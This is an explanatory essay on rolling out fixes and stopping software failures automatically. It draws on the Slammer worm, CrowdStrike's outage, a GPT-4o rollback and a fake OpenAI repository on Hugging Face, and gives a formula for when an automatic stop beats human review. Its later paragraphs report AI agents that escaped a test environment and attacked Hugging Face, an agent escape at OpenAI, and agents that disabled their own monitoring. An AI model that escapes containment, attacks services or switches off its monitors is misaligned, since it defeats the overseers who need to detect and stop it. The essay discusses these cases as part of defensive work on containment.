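Central control also helps with repair, because a company that can send a fault to everyone can usually send the correction to everyone too. The Slammer worm is a good argument for automatic updates. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw months earlier, but at least 75,000 machines didn't have it. If they had updated automatically, the worm would have had little to infect. CrowdStrike's outage, however, happened because machines did update automatically. Automatic updates are safer overall if known flaws that people neglect to patch do more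 damage than faulty updates. That is probably true for most ordinary software, but it doesn't justify sending every update to everyone at once.

Whether a central fix works depends on four things:

- The fix has to reach the affected system. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it ran the model itself, whereas many of the crashed Windows machines could not stay online to receive CrowdStrike's good file.
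- Somebody has to have a working version. If every earlier version has the same fault, there is nothing to roll back to, and writing a fix takes longer.
- Users have to accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone will install an update. Someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards has no reason to want them back.
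- The harm has to stop when the software changes. New software does not retrieve stolen data or take back bad advice.

A case from spring 2026 met only some of these conditions. Someone uploaded a malicious program to Hugging Face, disguised as a privacy tool from OpenAI. It reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The attackers may well have inflated the download count to make the program look trustworthy. Because the program was hosted centrally, Hugging Face could stop new downloads, but people who had already run it needed to change their passwords themselves.

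Hosted AI models usually meet the first three conditions, so their developers have less excuse than CrowdStrike for a slow recovery. They also have more reason to release updates in stages, because a change to a popular chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day or two.

### Stopping software automatically

Moore and colleagues concluded from Slammer that defences against fast worms must be automatic, because no administrator could respond in time. The same reasoning applies to any failure that grows substantially while people are still reading the alert. But an automatic system will sometimes stop something harmless, and whether it is still worth using depends on how fast real failures spread.

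Suppose an alert has a probability p of being real. If people investigate before acting, a real failure does extra harm H in the meantime. If a machine stops the activity at once, a false alarm costs C. Stopping automatically is the better bet when the expected harm from waiting, pH, is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − p)C. Rearranging gives

p > C / (C + H)

For a failure that doubles in time d, H is N₀ × (2^(t/d) − 1), measured in machines affected. If a false alarm does about as much harm as the failure has already done when the alert goes off (C = N₀), the threshold becomes 1 / 2^(t/d). With a human response time (t) of 5 hours 34 minutes, the threshold is about 2% for a failure that doubles hourly and 85% for one that doubles daily. These numbers are also illustrative. An automatic stop would be worthwhile against the faster failure even if 46 of every 47 alerts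 were false, but for the slower one it makes more sense to let a person look first unless the alert is very reliable.

The harm from a false alarm varies too, and is much lower for an internal test than for a system the public depends on. Network operators could block Slammer with little disruption because few important services used the same network port. Moore and colleagues thought that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

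Automated defences have also caused trouble. Falcon is a security product, and the file that crashed 8.5 million machines was meant to help it spot attacks. In July 2026, the safety filters on commercial AI models wrongly flagged Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked the models from helping. According to CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that month that defenders need open-weight models with capabilities comparable to those of attackers. They have a fair point about the harm false alarms do, though some of them also sell the hardware and services on which such models run.

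The evidence for automated containment of AI failures in 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from single incidents. Lupa.cz's *AI agenti OpenAI "utekli" z testovacího prostředí a hackli službu Hugging Face* reports the companies' claim that Hugging Face's automatic systems detected the July attack and eventually stopped it. The detection is well documented, but the claim that these systems stopped the attack is weaker because many of the agents' runs had already ended for unknown reasons.

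The escape at OpenAI on 20 September makes a better case for automation, though a hypothetical one. If the monitor that spotted the agent had been able to end the run, it would have saved more than two hours. Giving it that power would have risked losing some training progress to a false alarm. But an automatic stop is useful only if the agent can't disable it, and some of OpenAI's agents have already disabled their monitoring.

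No one seems to have published how often automatic systems stop AI failures in time, or how often they stop harmless work. Manifold's ledger of agent incidents can't show either rate, because it leaves out false alarms and many early successes. Developers could measure both fairly easily by recording every automatic stop and what turned out to have caused it.

Until people can respond, it makes sense to start with automatic actions that they can quickly reverse if the alarm was false, such as cutting an agent's network access. Deleting files or shutting down a public service should normally need a person's approval, unless the failure is spreading so fast that waiting would clearly be worse. None of this helps with an open-weight model that someone else is running, so the developer's last chance to stop anything automatically is before it publishes the weights.
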